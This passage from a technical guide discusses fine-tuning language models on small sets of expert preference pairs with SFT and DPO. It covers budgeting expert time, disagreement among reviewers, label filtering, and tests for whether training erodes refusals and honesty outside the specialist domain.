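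**Examples in the prompt** need the least expert time. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for six infertility cases, and Liu and colleagues gave these to a model as examples for generating reasoning for thousands of other cases, which they used to train the SFT model. In a separate test, they put two treatment guidelines in the SFT model's prompt and told it to consult them only when unsure. Average accuracy on the structured decisions fell from 76.7% to 75.0%. Models judge their own uncertainty poorly, so this is weak evidence against guidelines that apply to every case. Krishnan and colleagues had much better results with rules inferred from 20 pairs.

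A team can also run DPO directly on a handful of expert demonstrations, treating each expert answer as preferred and the model's own attempts at the same prompt as rejected. Ten demonstrations with ten attempts at each would give 100 pairs, but only ten preferred answers. Feng and Yang built their sonnet pairs this way and saw almost no gain, though they used GPT-2, which was very weak at writing.

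It makes sense to start with what takes the least expert time. With about 50 hours available, a team can spend about six on worked examples and ten on a rubric, then look at what the model still gets wrong. If the model lacks facts, the remaining 34 hours should go to example answers or corrections. If it writes good answers only some of the time, the team can use those hours to collect about 200 comparisons.

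OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends "thousands to tens of thousands" of preference pairs for DPO, after SFT on some of the preferred answers, and advises against using DPO to teach completely new tasks. The recommended size is a rule of thumb, and the guide cites no experiment on dataset size. Its demonstration uses 500 synthetic pairs, 400 of them for training, but these contrast gushing customer-service replies with curt ones, a difference that is easier to learn than most specialist distinctions.

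### Two or three experts are not a whole field

Labels from a few experts reflect those people's habits as well as the standards of their field, and more labels from the same people don't fix this. Liu and colleagues gave two fertility specialists the same 100 cases and asked them to compare the SFT model with one trained by reinforcement learning. One specialist preferred the SFT model 77.5% of the time, and the other preferred it 54% of the time.

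The two reviewers' average is 66%, which would have a standard error of about 3 points if all 200 verdicts were independent. As an estimate of what fertility specialists in general would prefer, it has a standard error of about 12 points, half the gap between the two reviewers, and even that figure is very rough because it rests on only two people. Adding reviewers would reduce both errors, whereas doubling the number of cases would reduce the 3-point error but hardly affect the 12-point one.

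The Icelandic study had a similar problem. Three legal experts ranked the models on the same five rulings. The main expert put the small DPO model last, while the other two on average put the Llama 2 SFT model last. If one expert labels all the training pairs, another should judge at least part of the final test. Otherwise, a model that has copied the first expert's quirks will appear to have learned the field's standard.

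Specialists may also judge answers differently from the people who will use them. A simplification expert knows the rules for accessible writing but may not know whether a sentence makes sense to a reader with an intellectual disability. The expert labels in Gao and colleagues' study were easier for a model to learn, but that doesn't prove they were a better guide to what those readers need.

### When disagreement looks like noise

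For *ClinAlign*, three physicians relabelled each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% and split two to one on the rest. Two very different explanations fit this result exactly:

- Every pair has a better answer, and each physician finds it 82% of the time, with independent errors.
- Physicians all agree on 40% of pairs, and on the other 60% the profession is evenly divided.

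If the first explanation is right, a majority vote picks the better answer 91% of the time, and label smoothing is a sensible precaution. If the second is right, the vote on most pairs depends on which three physicians labelled them. Training then teaches the model either one side of a real disagreement or an average of the two sides, which no physician holds.

Asking the same expert about the same pair a week or two later helps to show whether disagreement comes from inconsistent choices or from stable differences of opinion. Physicians would match their own earlier choices only 70% of the time under the first explanation, but nearly always under the second. Gao and colleagues included such repeats. Assuming evenly split choices, their agreement scores mean that the experts matched their own earlier choices on roughly 69% to 88% of pairs and one another on 62% to 77%. Some of their disagreement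 was therefore probably a stable difference of opinion.

When shown the same pair again, the labellers with intellectual disabilities mostly repeated their choice little more often than chance would predict. They chose the text on the right 63% of the time, although the texts were placed at random, so position alone could account for about a quarter of their choices. Another possible explanation is that the two texts were often equally easy to read.

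Automatic filters can mistake a minority view for carelessness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from

$$P(\text{user prefers the stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right),$$

where μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would prefer it. Suppose μ is 70%. A specialist who picks the stronger model only 54% of the time gets an attentiveness of 0.2, and the filter may discard their labels. But they may have read every answer closely and disliked the stronger model's habit of overstating the evidence. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their typical questions differ, but a team with three experts has too few people to group.

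Taking the majority vote on each pair of answers can produce inconsistent labels even when every expert is consistent. If three experts rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The combined labels then lack the consistent ordering that OpenAI's guide calls for.

When experts disagree about a comparison, the best remedy is often to find the condition missing from the prompt. Two cardiologists may disagree about a drug because one pictures a frail patient of 85 and the other a healthy one of 50. Adding the patient's age to the prompt turns one disputed pair into two clear ones. The team should therefore record who gave each label and, whenever experts disagree, a one-line reason. If the dispute remains, an answer that explains both positions may be better than either original, and an expert can write it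 as an SFT example.

### Effects outside the domain

A short run on a narrow set can leave general ability almost unchanged. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes using DPO on 89 pairs, labelled by an AI judge, to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's writing sound less artificial. The new model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost two and tied four. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, a change within noise. But a broad test can miss damage to a single skill, such as the loss of sorting accuracy that Yuan found after training on company filings.

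There is less evidence on refusals and honesty. Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell, but their pairs were all answers to unsafe requests. Savage, Liu and Harðarson and their colleagues didn't test whether DPO changed refusals or honesty, so the usual effect of ordinary specialist pairs on either is unknown.

If a pharmacist regularly rejects answers that only say "ask your doctor", the model may learn to be less cautious with requests it should refuse. If the preferred answers also tend to sound more certain, the model may learn to sound certain even when its answers are unreliable. *Preferred, Not Safer* examines whether clinicians penalize refusals and advice to seek further care when they compare answers, since any model trained on their comparisons would pick up that bias.

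Developers who start from an already aligned model risk losing the most, because the model learned to refuse requests and admit ignorance from earlier training data that the 300 new pairs don't contain. The DPO loss doesn't directly protect behaviour on other prompts, and a low KL divergence on specialist questions doesn't guarantee a low one elsewhere.

The team should run both the original and the trained model on three additional sets of prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming (such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose), and questions that can't be answered from the information given. Two hundred prompts of each kind take little or no specialist time. If the original model refuses 200 harmful requests and the trained model still refuses all of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of refusals lost runs from 0 to 1.9%.

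If a behaviour has shifted, an earlier checkpoint may still have the original behaviour. The team can also add an SFT term on the original model's own good answers to the affected prompts. With LoRA, a simpler precaution is to switch on the added weights only for specialist requests and use the original model for everything else. Refusal tests then matter most within the specialist field, because harmful requests there would still reach the trained model.
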